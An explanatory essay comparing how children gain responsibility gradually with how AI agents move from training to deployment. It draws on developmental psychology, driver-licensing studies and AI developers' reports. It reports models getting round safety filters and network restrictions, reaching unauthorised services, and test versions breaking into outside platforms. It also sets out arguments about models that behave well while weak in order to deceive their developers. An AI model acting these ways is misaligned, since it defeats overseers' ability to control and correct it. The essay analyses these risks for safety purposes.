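# Gradual responsibility in childhood and the step from training to deployment in AI

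## The comparison between growing up and being deployed

Parents usually hand over responsibility gradually. A six-year-old looks after a hamster while a parent quietly checks the water bottle. A little later the child gets pocket money and is free to waste it. At ten or eleven the child may get a house key and spend two hours alone after school. Parents have some evidence from each step before they allow the next, and most of the mistakes are minor enough to talk over at supper.

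An AI agent, a model that uses software tools as well as answering questions, reaches its first real job differently. Its developer has it practise on simulated office work, with invented invoices, a mock bank portal and a program that scores the result. Once it scores well enough, a company can connect the same agent to its actual accounts. Developers already test for what might go wrong there. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company checked the model in realistic workplace settings for unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as a model for complex professional work such as building financial models.

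An adult with a house key has spent years making small mistakes and having other people correct them. Does an AI system with a company's bank login have anything equivalent, and if not, how much does that matter?

### How a current model is made and released

A large language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from the text it receives. Training adjusts these weights.

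In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (roughly a word or part of one) across a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top bracket on the form.

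After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, pleasant or not. Developers narrow this range through fine-tuning, in which they train the model on examples of the conduct they want and people compare answers and mark the better one. The target for the Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's long statement of the values and behaviour it intends. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, adds that workers on outside data platforms choose between responses and try to provoke bad ones.

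Reinforcement learning follows or overlaps with fine-tuning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent does this inside a training environment, a constructed setting with its own tools and scoring. In the mock accounts department, for example, the model makes fifty attempts at matching payments to invoices. A script checks the totals, and whatever the model did in the attempts that passed becomes slightly more likely next time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits this kind of training with teaching models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. In the simplest version, the score is the only correction the model gets. Nobody explains why paying an invoice twice is wrong, and if the script can't detect a double payment, the mistake goes uncorrected.

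During training, developers save copies of the weights, called snapshots, and test several of them. Anthropic bases its final judgement of catastrophic risk on the version it plans to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. The developer's staff then use the model internally, under tighter controls than in the past. OpenAI's Astra models must now pass alignment tests before internal use, then spend a period in restricted use before employees can run them widely as coding agents. A monitoring system pages people who can stop the work. Anthropic also monitored Opus 5 during internal use. In fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored outputs, it caught the model trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, trying to reach a service it should not have used. In each case the model was trying to finish the user's task.

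Public release can take more than one form. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for a June 2026 release, covers two configurations with the same weights. Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, and Fable 5 is for everyone else and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

After deployment, a model's weights usually stay fixed. If a bookkeeper tells the agent that it has paid the wrong supplier, the correction lasts only as long as it remains in the text of the session or in notes that the software saves. The weights don't change, for that bookkeeper or for any other customer. A developer can gather such complaints and train on them, but users then get the result as a new version under a new name. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists each model under its own identifier and gives Claude Fable 5.2 an earliest retirement date one year after its launch.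 Sometimes the developer finds a fault before the public does. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because it wasn't good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 nearly two months later.

### Four things that grow together in childhood

In this comparison, *stakes* are how much harm a mistake can do and how far anyone can undo it. Whether the harm can be undone matters as much as its size. A wrong entry in a ledger and a payment to a fraudster who has since vanished may involve the same sum, but the entry is easier to correct. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it writes that humanity doesn't need to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but does need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes. *Autonomy* is how much a child or an AI system may do without someone approving each step.

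A *correction loop* is a cycle in which a learner acts, someone or something detects a mistake, and the learner changes before the next, larger task. The loop fails if any step is missing, such as when a mistake goes undetected or the learner can't change.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it later meets. A small experiment by Anthropic illustrates the problem, although it compared two tests rather than training and deployment. On a task of designing RNA sequences with a two-hour limit, Opus 5 did about as well as the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic also had both models plan and run a protein-design project on their own, with 24 hours and a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried the project twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal, and the other produced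 nothing and went silent for the final eight hours. Three runs, two of them with an unfinished model, are weak evidence. Still, the results on the short task gave little indication of those on the long one, and the difference between any test and work on a company's live accounts could easily be larger.

Four things change between giving a child a hamster and giving them a house key: the difficulty of the task, the stakes, the child's independence, and how long the same adults have been correcting the child. These are distinct, although they tend to rise together and are easy to confuse. Turning a key, for example, is much easier than keeping a hamster alive. The key is still the bigger step because it lets the child into an empty house, and parents are willing to take it because they have known the child for ten years.

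Difficulty has the plainest counterpart in AI training. Developers choose the tasks, and they have a practical reason to fit them to the model's current ability, since a task that the model always fails or always passes gives reinforcement learning little to work with. (The psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone, is a loose relative of this idea.)

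The comparison is looser when it comes to stakes. Inside a simulation, a disastrous transfer results in the same low score whether the mock account holds ten pounds or ten million. Making the tasks harder doesn't make the consequences any more real. Real consequences begin with internal use and grow with release, so the nearest thing to pocket money is a limited deployment of some kind. Practice also isn't always as harmless as it looks. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its research environments, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried out smaller ones. Bloomberg reported that test versions of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had got into other organisations' platforms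 online, and that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

A child's growing independence corresponds to an AI agent's widening permissions. A company can have a person approve every payment the agent proposes, then only payments above some limit, then none. OpenAI's period of restricted internal use is a similar step. Training, though, often reverses the order of childhood. Small children and models in training both have little at stake, but the child has little freedom while the model has a great deal, because thousands of its attempts run unattended and are scored at the end. By the time a person first supervises the agent closely, it may have had long practice at working unsupervised.

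The length of correction is the hardest of the four to match, partly because it isn't clear what counts as the same learner. One set of weights goes through an enormous number of corrections between the start of pretraining and the final snapshot, though this can take little calendar time. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026 and Anthropic released it on 24 July, so the last of its training and the testing of its final snapshot took three months at most. After that, the corrections to those weights stop, and a successor, which may or may not be built from them, eventually replaces the model. Developers do use one model's record when judging the next. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 poses very low alignment risk rests partly on its earlier assessment of Fable 5 and on the absence of new warning signs. This is reasonable evidence, but some of it concerns a different model, much as parents might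 trust a child with a key because her older sister was careful with hers.

This already matters for current models. Anthropic places Opus 5 in its risk category for AI systems in high-stakes settings. People rely heavily on these systems, which have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and to hide it.

### Why the comparison matters for alignment

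Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe alignment as the challenge of making AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. Much of the research on it relies on theory or on experiments with models. Some researchers think the field has neglected the one success it can inspect, which is people. Most people come to care about others within a single lifetime. Evolution gave them a way of learning rather than attachments to a specific sister or dog, and each person's values grow out of that learning and the surroundings it happens in. So a mechanism by which a general intelligence acquires decent values certainly exists, and somebody could work out how it operates. These researchers point out that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamics of bird flight also apply to machines that can.

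The careful version of this argument is a case for finding the mechanism by which most children turn out well, and then seeing which parts of it matter. It is not a prediction that AI will turn out well because most children do.

Sceptics answer that the mechanism probably depends on conditions that won't hold for AI, above all a rough equality of power. They point to how badly people treat animals. They also argue that someone who had held all the power in the world since birth, and had learned that destroying the other side ends any dispute, would be unlikely to grow up kind. Defenders reply that loving parents and animal-rights campaigners do care about the weaker party. They add that people differ widely in how much they care, and that picking the best of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection (log₂ 1000 ≈ 10), which suggests there is room to strengthen whatever makes some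 people care more. At least one defender, however, agrees with the sceptics about the person born with total power.

That concession makes gradual responsibility relevant to the argument. The tyrant has the same brain as everyone else, but he never went through a stage when his powers were small and someone else could enforce a correction. If human values turn out tolerably well partly because children start with small powers, then the human example is evidence about learners who grow up that way. It is much weaker evidence about a system that goes directly from a simulation to access to the company's bank account.

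The stages may also be incidental to how children learn values. Perhaps parents limit responsibility mainly to keep a clumsy child safe, while the values come from affection, imitation and a lot of conversation. In that case, AI training could omit the stages without losing anything. Observing ordinary families won't easily settle this, because difficulty, stakes, independence and years of correction nearly always increase together.

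Even then, the stages would still have a second use, which is to show parents how far they can trust the child. If a child lies about looking after the hamster, the parents have a reason to doubt that the child is ready for a house key. This use carries over to AI regardless of how values form. Anthropic gives much the same reason for wanting human oversight: training is imperfect, a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct these before they spread.

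The comparison may also give upbringing too much credit for making adults safe to delegate to. Voudouris and colleagues note that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate to people, but still do not constrain AI systems. A new bookkeeper, for example, has a contract, an auditor and a reputation to lose, as well as an upbringing.

People who take the comparison seriously hold roughly four views. Some think low-stakes practice isn't enough, because an AI system will at some point be able to disempower humanity, and its values have to be right the first time that happens. Others think deployment is already gradual, because developers release each model under limits and learn from it before releasing the next. A third view is that a model is corrected far more often and more thoroughly in training than any child is while growing up. The fourth is a proposal that developers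 should bring AI up in stages and widen its powers as it shows it can use them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether good conduct in practice carries over to real use, whether AI systems have received their responsibilities gradually or in jumps, and whether people can still correct a model's mistakes in time once it is deployed.

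## How adults hand over responsibility to children

### Work a child can do with help

Much of what teachers say about handing tasks to children goes back to a short text by Lev Vygotsky, who worked in the Soviet Union and died in 1934. In the text, recently translated as *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017), he asks the reader to imagine two children who both test at a mental age of seven when working alone. When an adult helps them with leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one child solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other solves only those meant for children of seven and a half.

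The zone of proximal development is the difference between what a child can do with an adult's guidance and what the child can do alone. Two children whom an ordinary test rates as equals can have different zones, such as two years for one and six months for the other. Vygotsky treats the zone as a forecast of what the child will soon be able to do without help.

He also concludes from it that good teaching runs ahead of development. His example is a group of special schools that taught entirely through visual aids because their pupils were poor at abstract thought. In his view, this made the difficulty worse because the pupils got no practice at abstract thought, which they would never develop unaided.

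The rule is based on Vygotsky's theory that each higher mental ability appears twice, first between people and later inside the child. For example, children argue with one another, and have to justify what they say, before they can check their own thoughts in private. Vygotsky briefly extends the theory to conduct, citing Jean Piaget's work on how moral judgement grows out of collaboration. This is the closest the text comes to discussing how children acquire values.

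Nearly all the examples given for the zone of proximal development are school subjects such as arithmetic, reading and writing, where a wrong answer does no damage. The zone therefore describes how difficult a task is for a child and takes almost no account of the harm a mistake could do. A teacher can use it to judge whether a girl is ready for fractions, but it doesn't help her parents decide whether to send her to the bank with the rent. Plenty of children could steer a car round an empty car park with a parent beside them, so steering is within their zone, but that doesn't mean they should drive to school.

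Later writers who use the zone of proximal development often fail to distinguish how difficult a task is from how much harm a mistake could do. Popular accounts illustrate the zone with learning to drive, because the instructor gives less guidance as the pupil improves. The example fits in that respect, but the instructor also has a brake pedal to keep a mistake from killing someone, whether or not the pupil learns from it.

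The text also gives a reason not to treat success at one task as a qualification for the next. Vygotsky reports experiments by Edward Thorndike and others in which practice at one narrow skill hardly improved another. Adults who had practised judging short lines, for instance, did badly with long ones. Vygotsky didn't accept Thorndike's conclusion that the mind is a bundle of separate habits. He thought that some kinds of learning spread much further than others, and that how far they spread had to be found out subject by subject. On that view, a boy who has looked after a hamster well has given his parents good evidence that he can care for hamsters, but weaker evidence that he can be trusted with house keys.

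The zone of proximal development later became famous, but Gillen (2000) argues in *Versions of Vygotsky* that Vygotsky probably thought it was neither important nor original.

### Scaffolding and its withdrawal

Vygotsky was fairly vague about how an adult should help. The usual answer comes from *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), a paper by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross that didn't cite him. In their study, one tutor helped 30 children aged three to five as each tried to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. Wood, Bruner and Ross used the word "scaffolding" for help that lets a child finish a task the child couldn't finish alone.

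The puzzle is hard because its structure only becomes obvious near the end. A child who has never seen a finished layer can't easily tell whether two blocks pushed together are progress. The tutor had to keep in mind both the correct solution and what the child currently thought it was. She aimed to leave as much as possible to the child. She tried words first, stepped in physically only when words failed, and decided what to do next based on the child's latest success or failure.

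The adult helping the children build with blocks changed her role according to their ages. She spent much of her time with the three-year-olds drawing them into the task and showing them what the blocks could do. Four-year-olds could make more use of spoken corrections. The five-year-olds did most of the building themselves and wanted her mainly to check it.

From these sessions the three psychologists drew six functions of scaffolding. The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* gives them in a 1990 wording by the psychologist Barbara Rogoff. In terms of the pyramid, they come to this:

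- The tutor gets the child interested in building the pyramid, when the child might prefer to knock blocks over.
- She cuts down the number of steps, perhaps by handing over two blocks that belong together.
- She keeps the child working towards the pyramid after the first pair fits.
- She points out where the child's construction differs from a correct one.
- She controls "frustration and risk".
- She demonstrates an ideal version of a step that the child has already half managed.

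Only the fifth function touches on stakes, and only lightly. Wood, Bruner and Ross suggested that solving a problem should be less dangerous or stressful with a tutor than without one. Nothing a three-year-old did with the blocks could hurt anybody. The dangers the researchers had in mind were that a child would feel foolish and give up, or would come to depend on the tutor.

Wood later described withdrawing help as a problem of self-control for the adult. In *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), the text of a 2002 talk, he describes a tutor who moves from doing the task to guiding it and then fades out, "ultimately remaining mute and inactive". He thought the constant effort not to step in was one reason teachers of young children go home exhausted.

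His best example of the skill is a six-year-old girl. He and his colleagues gave pairs of children some coins and asked whether they had enough to buy things. The girl understood that a ten-pence piece stands for ten pennies, but her partner didn't. Asked about an eraser costing 18 pence, he counted the ten-pence piece as one and said they couldn't afford it. She picked up the coin, told him it was ten, and counted on slowly through the pennies to 18. When the adult invited the boy to try again, he started from ten and got it right. The next day he solved a range of similar problems without help.

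This is a complete correction loop in a very small example, with a check the next day on whether the change had lasted without the helper. It was also an unusually good case, because Wood had deliberately chosen children who were on the verge of understanding. Most of the other young tutors were much less capable, and some who could do the sums well were no use at helping.

Teachers call the same sequence the gradual release of responsibility, a name that the reading researchers David Pearson and Margaret Gallagher introduced in 1983. The teacher does the task in front of the class, then does it with the pupils, then watches them do it, and finally lets them do it alone. "Responsibility" here means responsibility for getting the work done, and if a pupil reads a page badly at the final stage, the mistake has no consequences beyond the reading itself.

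### How well the evidence supports scaffolding

The 1976 paper described one tutor and had no comparison group, so it could show what skilled help looked like but not whether it worked better than another kind. In 1978, Wood and two other colleagues tested this by turning the tutor's policy into a rule: give more help after a failure and less after a success. They taught 32 children to build the pyramid in one of four ways: with demonstrations, with spoken instruction only, by alternating the two, or with a tutor who followed the rule. Every child then tried the puzzle alone, and those whose tutor had followed the rule did far better than the others.

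Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* gives effect sizes of between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations, which would mean that the average child in the favoured group did better than practically every child in the others. Each group had eight children. An advantage that large ought to have worried people, but the result went into textbooks, teacher training and classroom inspections, and nobody reported a direct replication for more than 40 years.

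*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication that randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of instruction with the same puzzle. The tutoring rule made no difference to how well the children did alone. Sloppier tutoring probably doesn't explain this result, since tutors followed their instructions 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the original study.

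Hendrick notes that the three comparison groups did about as well in the replication as in the 1978 experiment. Only the group that had the rule performed differently, and the eight children in that group in 1978 had attempted the puzzle far more often than anyone in the replication. They may just have been unusually keen, as random assignment can easily put the keen children together when groups are that small. In reply to Smit, Wood suggested that the world small children grow up in has changed a great deal since the 1970s, which may be true but is hard to test.

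The failed replication counts against a simple recipe for one session with a three-year-old. Neither experiment tried to measure whether children gain from help that parents withdraw over months or years. According to Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit thinks that whether scaffolding works depends on timing and dosage in ways that a step-by-step plan leaves out. Wood had come to a similar view long before. He said he had once thought it fairly straightforward to decide when to step in, but no longer did.

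The idea that adults hand over tasks gradually, and that children learn better because of it, has less experimental support than its popularity suggests. It is a plausible description of what good tutors do, but the block experiments can't support an argument that AI training lacks something proven to help children learn.

Most people began to treat scaffolding and the zone of proximal development as one idea only after 1978, when *Mind in Society*, a collection of Vygotsky's writings, reached English readers. Recent advocates quoted by Hendrick have expanded that idea to include the routines and norms that let pupils "take risks safely". This is a sensible aim for a school, but it concerns the consequences of mistakes, and neither Vygotsky's example of two children nor the wooden pyramid study offers evidence about those.

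### Why protection may help children learn

Other research does address the consequences of mistakes. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist who has also written about bringing up AI, starts from a trade-off that computer scientists call explore versus exploit. A learner can exploit what has worked best so far, or explore by trying something else, which will usually turn out worse but occasionally reveals something better. For example, someone who always orders the same dish at a restaurant avoids bad meals but may miss a dish they would like more.

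In *Childhood as a Solution to Explore–Exploit Tensions* (2020), Gopnik argues that humans handle the trade-off between exploring and exploiting what they know partly by dividing the two across a lifetime. Children explore while adults feed and protect them, then exploit what they have learned when they grow up. She compares this to simulated annealing, a search method in computing that begins with large, almost random jumps between possible solutions and gradually makes smaller ones. If the search settled down too early, it might get stuck on a mediocre solution nearby.

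Protection matters in this account because exploring is risky for anyone who has to live off the results. A farmer who tries an unknown seed on every field may starve, but a four-year-old can safely plant gravel to see whether it grows because adults provide the child's food.

*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Emily Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) describes an experiment in which children and adults meet a series of blocks and choose whether to try each one. Some blocks win a reward and others lose some of it, and players can learn which kind a block is only by trying it. A bad experience can put a player off a whole class of blocks, most of which are fine. Avoiding them all feels prudent and prevents further losses, but the player never discovers the error. Adults tended to make this mistake. Young children kept trying blocks that the adults avoided,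 and they ended up with a better idea of the real rule.

The result fits Gopnik's theory, though it tests only part of it. Children explored and learned more at this task, but the experiment doesn't show that protection was the reason, because nobody varied how protected they were, and the most anyone could lose was a few points in a game. Gopnik also notes that animals with long childhoods, such as crows, tend to be more flexible learners than animals with short ones, such as chickens, but this is a correlation across species that differ in many other ways.

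If the theory is right, low stakes would let children try things that a cautious adult wouldn't and find out where the adult is wrong. That would give adults a reason to keep stakes low even when a child isn't clumsy.

### Adolescence as a learner's permit

Protection of this kind can't last, since at some point the child has to make decisions that count. In *The Changing Legal World of Adolescence* (1982), the legal scholar Franklin Zimring proposed that the law treat adolescence as a learner's permit. He argued that people learn to make free choices by making them, and that beginners will make some bad ones. The law should therefore let adolescents decide more and more for themselves, while ensuring that those who decide badly reach adulthood with their prospects reasonably intact.

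Several familiar rules make the consequences of a bad decision smaller for an adolescent than for an adult, and the difference shrinks with age. In many places a 16-year-old who signs a foolish contract can get out of it. Juvenile courts generally impose shorter sentences than adult courts and keep more of their records closed, so a theft at 15 needn't decide which jobs are open to someone at 30. The adolescent still faces a consequence, and Zimring thought there should be one, because young people have to learn that they are answerable for what they do.

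Zimring's argument was about what the law should do, so one can accept it without data on whether lenient courts produce more responsible adults. Not everyone accepted it, and during the 1990s many US states made it easier to try adolescents as adults, partly on the ground that a 16-year-old who kills someone does as much harm as a 40-year-old who does.

As that objection shows, the whole approach is limited because a lighter sentence reduces the consequences of a mistake for the person who made it but does nothing for the victim. To limit the harm to other people, somebody has to restrict what the learner can do. Legislators did this when they took up the actual learner's permit, which Zimring had used as a metaphor.

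### Graduated driver licensing

A car is probably the most dangerous thing that most teenagers control. Many US states used to give 16-year-olds full licences after little more than a short test. New Zealand had already adopted graduated licensing, which grants driving privileges in three stages, and since the mid-1990s most of these states have done the same.

In the first stage of graduated driver licensing, the learner may drive only with a supervising adult in the car, usually for a minimum number of months and often for a minimum number of hours. In the intermediate stage, the teenager may drive alone, but not late at night or with a car full of friends. A full licence removes those limits, which target situations in which young drivers crash unusually often. Difficulty, stakes and independence all increase with each stage, but legislators set the limits with crashes in mind. As a result,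 this is one of the few cases where anyone has raised autonomy in fixed steps and measured the results.

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (2011) is a systematic review by Kelly Russell, Ben Vandermeer and Lisa Hartling for the Cochrane Collaboration. It found that crashes fell in nearly every place that researchers had studied, and that they fell more among 16-year-olds than among teenagers as a whole.

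None of this evidence comes from randomised trials, because states do not assign night-driving restrictions at random. Researchers instead compare crashes before and after a law, or between places with and without one. Other factors, such as safer cars or higher petrol prices, can also affect these comparisons, although good studies use older drivers as a check. The comparisons are still more informative than comparing strict and lenient parents, because the law changes on a known date for careful and careless families alike.

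The fall in crashes may not mean that teenagers became better drivers. Many of the studies count crashes per head of population, including teenagers who don't drive, so a law that keeps half the 16-year-olds off the road at midnight will reduce that figure even if none of them becomes a better driver. Fewer crashes are good news for parents whatever the reason, but the reason matters to anyone who wants to know whether gradual responsibility teaches people to handle full responsibility.

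Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall came closer to that question in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011). They compared fatal crashes across US states over roughly two decades, as the states brought in programmes of different strength, and they looked at each year of age separately:

| Age of driver | Fatal crashes under the stronger programmes, compared with no programme |
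|---|---|
| 16 | Substantially lower |
| 17 | No clear difference |
| 18 | Somewhat higher |
| 19 | No clear difference |
| 16 to 19 together | No clear difference |

The stronger programmes restricted both night driving and passengers. Their benefit at 16 did not carry on to 18, as it should have if they had simply produced better drivers. Masten and colleagues offered two possible reasons. Some teenagers may wait until 18, when in most states the graduated rules no longer apply, and then start as complete novices with no restrictions. Others may go through all the stages but reach 18 with less practice at driving alone, at night or with friends, because the rules had kept them from it.

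If teenagers are waiting until they are old enough to skip the stages, the remedy is to apply the stages to every new driver, whatever their age. If the stages themselves deprive people of practice, then protecting drivers early on adds to the risk later. Totals by age aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. They also don't prove that the laws caused the rise at 18, which was small. Over all four ages together, the figures were compatible with the laws saving a modest number of lives or none.

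### The jump when the supervisor gets out

Even with all these stages, the change from driving with an adult in the passenger seat to driving alone is abrupt. Researchers have looked closely at what happens after that change.

In *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months of driving* (2003), Daniel Mayhew, Herbert Simpson and Anita Pak followed new drivers in Nova Scotia, Canada. Learners with a supervisor rarely crashed. The crash rate was highest in the first month of driving alone, then fell steeply over the following months.

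Official records leave out near-crashes, so Pnina Gershon and colleagues recorded teenagers' driving directly in *Crash Risk and Risky Driving Behavior Among Adolescents During Learner and Independent Driving Periods* (2018). They kept cameras and sensors in the cars of a group of teenagers in Virginia from the learner stage into the first year of solo driving. While an adult sat beside them, the teenagers had crashes and near-crashes at about the same rate as experienced adult drivers. In their first months of driving alone, the rate was several times as high, and they braked, accelerated and cornered more sharply.

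The researchers compared the same teenagers before and after, so the difference can't be due to reckless people getting licences sooner. It still has more than one possible cause. The adult may have been pointing out hazards, in which case the teenager had never driven as well as it appeared. Or the teenager may have been able to drive gently but stopped bothering when nobody was watching. Solo drivers probably also go to different places, at different times and in different moods. Sensor data can't show whether the sharper braking and cornering came from poor anticipation or showing off.

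Whatever the mixture, a good record under supervision was a poor guide to the first months without it, even though the drivers had practised in conditions that most designers of training would like to have: the same car, many of the same roads, real traffic and real danger. The largest change was that the supervisor was no longer in the car. People too, then, go through a jump in responsibility when supervision ends, and some of them die as a result.

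Several things keep the jump from being worse. The intermediate stage keeps a new driver from starting to drive alone, at night and with a car full of friends all in the same week. Parents often still own the car and can take back the key. A crash can also hurt the driver, who therefore usually shares some of other people's interest in avoiding one. The dangerous period is fairly short, because new drivers can learn quickly from a near miss. Finally, each teenager goes through it separately, so when one driver misjudges a bend, other new drivers don't become more likely to misjudge it.

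### Freedom that comes too early

Licensing laws put every teenager on the same schedule, but parents decide for themselves when to hand over responsibility at home, and some stop supervising long before their children are ready. Thomas Dishion, Sarah Nelson and Bernadette Bullock called the result premature autonomy in *Premature adolescent autonomy* (2004).

Researchers in a long-running study of boys in Oregon repeatedly assessed how closely parents monitored and guided their sons. They also filmed the boys talking with a friend to see how much the two encouraged each other when they talked about breaking rules. Parents of boys who were already antisocial tended to withdraw as their sons entered adolescence, while other parents were still monitoring theirs. Problem behaviour in late adolescence was worst among boys who had both a disengaged family and a friend who encouraged talk of rule-breaking.

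The study shows that children sometimes gain autonomy for a reason quite unlike the one in the hamster-and-house-key story. These parents gave their sons more freedom because they had run out of energy to refuse, not because they had watched them cope with smaller freedoms. The study can't establish that early freedom harms children, because the boys who got it had already given trouble. The same difficulties could have driven the parents' withdrawal, the boys' choice of friends and their later offending.

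Keeping tight control for longer doesn't work well either, at least with some kinds of control. Martin Pinquart's *Associations of parenting dimensions and styles with externalizing problems of children and adolescents* (2017) combined the results of more than a thousand studies. Children had slightly fewer externalising problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking, when parents allowed more autonomy, and also when parents set clear rules and kept track of what the children were doing. They had more when parents relied on harsh punishment or on psychological control, which means using guilt or the withdrawal of affection to influence a child.

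Rules and freedom were thus both associated with better behaviour, which makes sense if a parent can set a curfew and still let the child choose where to go until then. But the associations were small, and while parenting predicted later changes in children's behaviour, the behaviour also predicted later changes in parenting. A father who has stopped asking where his son goes at night may have contributed to the son's bad behaviour, or he may have stopped asking because his son no longer answers.

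## The view that AI must be right before its mistakes can be survived

When a teenager dies in a crash, other people can study what happened and change the licensing rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a bad enough mistake with a powerful AI system would leave nobody alive to do this. Developers would therefore have to get the system's values right before anyone could test them in conditions where such a mistake is possible.

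Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the case in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism first published in 2022 and hosted on MIRI's website. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can reason about as wide a range of things as people can.

Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful system that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects that researchers would solve the problem with simple methods if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he thinks they won't get the retries.

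### From safe training to dangerous work

A model in the mock accounts department can pay the wrong supplier a thousand times and improve with each low score, but nobody can train a model that way on an action that kills the people scoring it. If a model starts out with bad goals, its developers have to correct them while it is still "passively safe", Yudkowsky's term for being too weak to do serious harm whatever its goals are.

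The work Yudkowsky has in mind for powerful AI is not passively safe. His usual example is nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), because a system that could design useful machines could also design lethal ones. Developers also couldn't pay for a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, even if every failure were harmless, so the system would need to learn its skills on cheaper, easier tasks and then transfer them. He concludes that its good conduct would have to transfer just as far as its skills. He calls this the distributional leap, a distribution shift into unusually dangerous tasks. Keeping to the safer tasks wouldn't help for long, in his view, because other developers would reach the same level of ability within a few years.

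Greater intelligence is part of the shift. A more capable system has more options in the world and probably new ways of thinking, so faults that developers suppressed in a weaker model may return, and new ones may appear. For example, a model can't behave well just to mislead its developers until it understands a fair amount about them. Yudkowsky guesses that if this kind of deception comes about midway in the order in which problems appear, roughly half of the problems will first appear after it. He says he is guessing in ignorance, so the estimate should be treated only as a guess.

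He considers whether developers could provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. This would help if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, produced them in a weak model, and found cures that still worked on a strong one, but he doubts they would manage all of this. The hardest condition to produce early is a real opportunity to overpower the developers, since a system has that opportunity only once it is dangerous. He expects that training a weak model on a toy version of that opportunity would give it a patchwork of habits that would break down in a much more capable system. The developers would also be beginners, because all their experience would come from systems that couldn't hurt them.

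Yudkowsky calls the first time such a system operates the "first critical try". He accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. But if the system kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

These steps aren't equally secure. It is almost a logical truth that nobody can train a model on mistakes that kill everyone. The claim that many serious problems will appear only once AI is capable enough to be that dangerous is a forecast, and Yudkowsky's main precedent for it is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and for most of prehistory human desires served that end well enough. Then people quickly became much more capable and invented contraception. He considers human evolution the only case so far of an optimising process producing a general intelligence.

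One precedent is weak evidence, and this one differs from AI training in at least one relevant way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them care about it directly. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in training, from text they have written. It may not act on those concepts, but later training can use them.

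### The mock dictator

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, restated the argument for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of its online supplements, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into the period before an AI system can kill everyone or resist attempts to change it, and the period after. Developers have to do all their testing in the first period, and the results have to hold in the second.

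They ask the reader to imagine choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country. The country first makes him mock dictator of his town to see whether he abuses his power. If he did the job well for a year, the townspeople would learn something about his patience and diligence. They still wouldn't know whether he would use an army to intimidate parliament, because he has never had one. The townspeople could also beat him up or refuse him the larger job if he misbehaved.

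Suppose Bob secretly wants to rule the country for his own benefit. His best plan is to be an excellent mock dictator, which is also what he would be if he were honest. The trial would expose an impulsive or stupid Bob, but a patient, selfish Bob would look the same in it as a good one.

An obvious improvement would be to fool Bob into believing he already has the army. Developers could similarly let a model believe it has a chance to seize control, then train it not to take that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on a model that is easy enough to fool. They add that being told about a weapon is quite different from building one and understanding it in detail.

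Developers might also try to read the model's thoughts and predict what it would do with real power. They would need a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and nobody could test that theory at the level of capability where it mattered. A system might design its own successors, whose internal workings could be unlike anything the researchers had studied.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to having several very capable AI systems police one another. People could test the arrangement on weaker systems, but it would still have to work the first time failure would be fatal.

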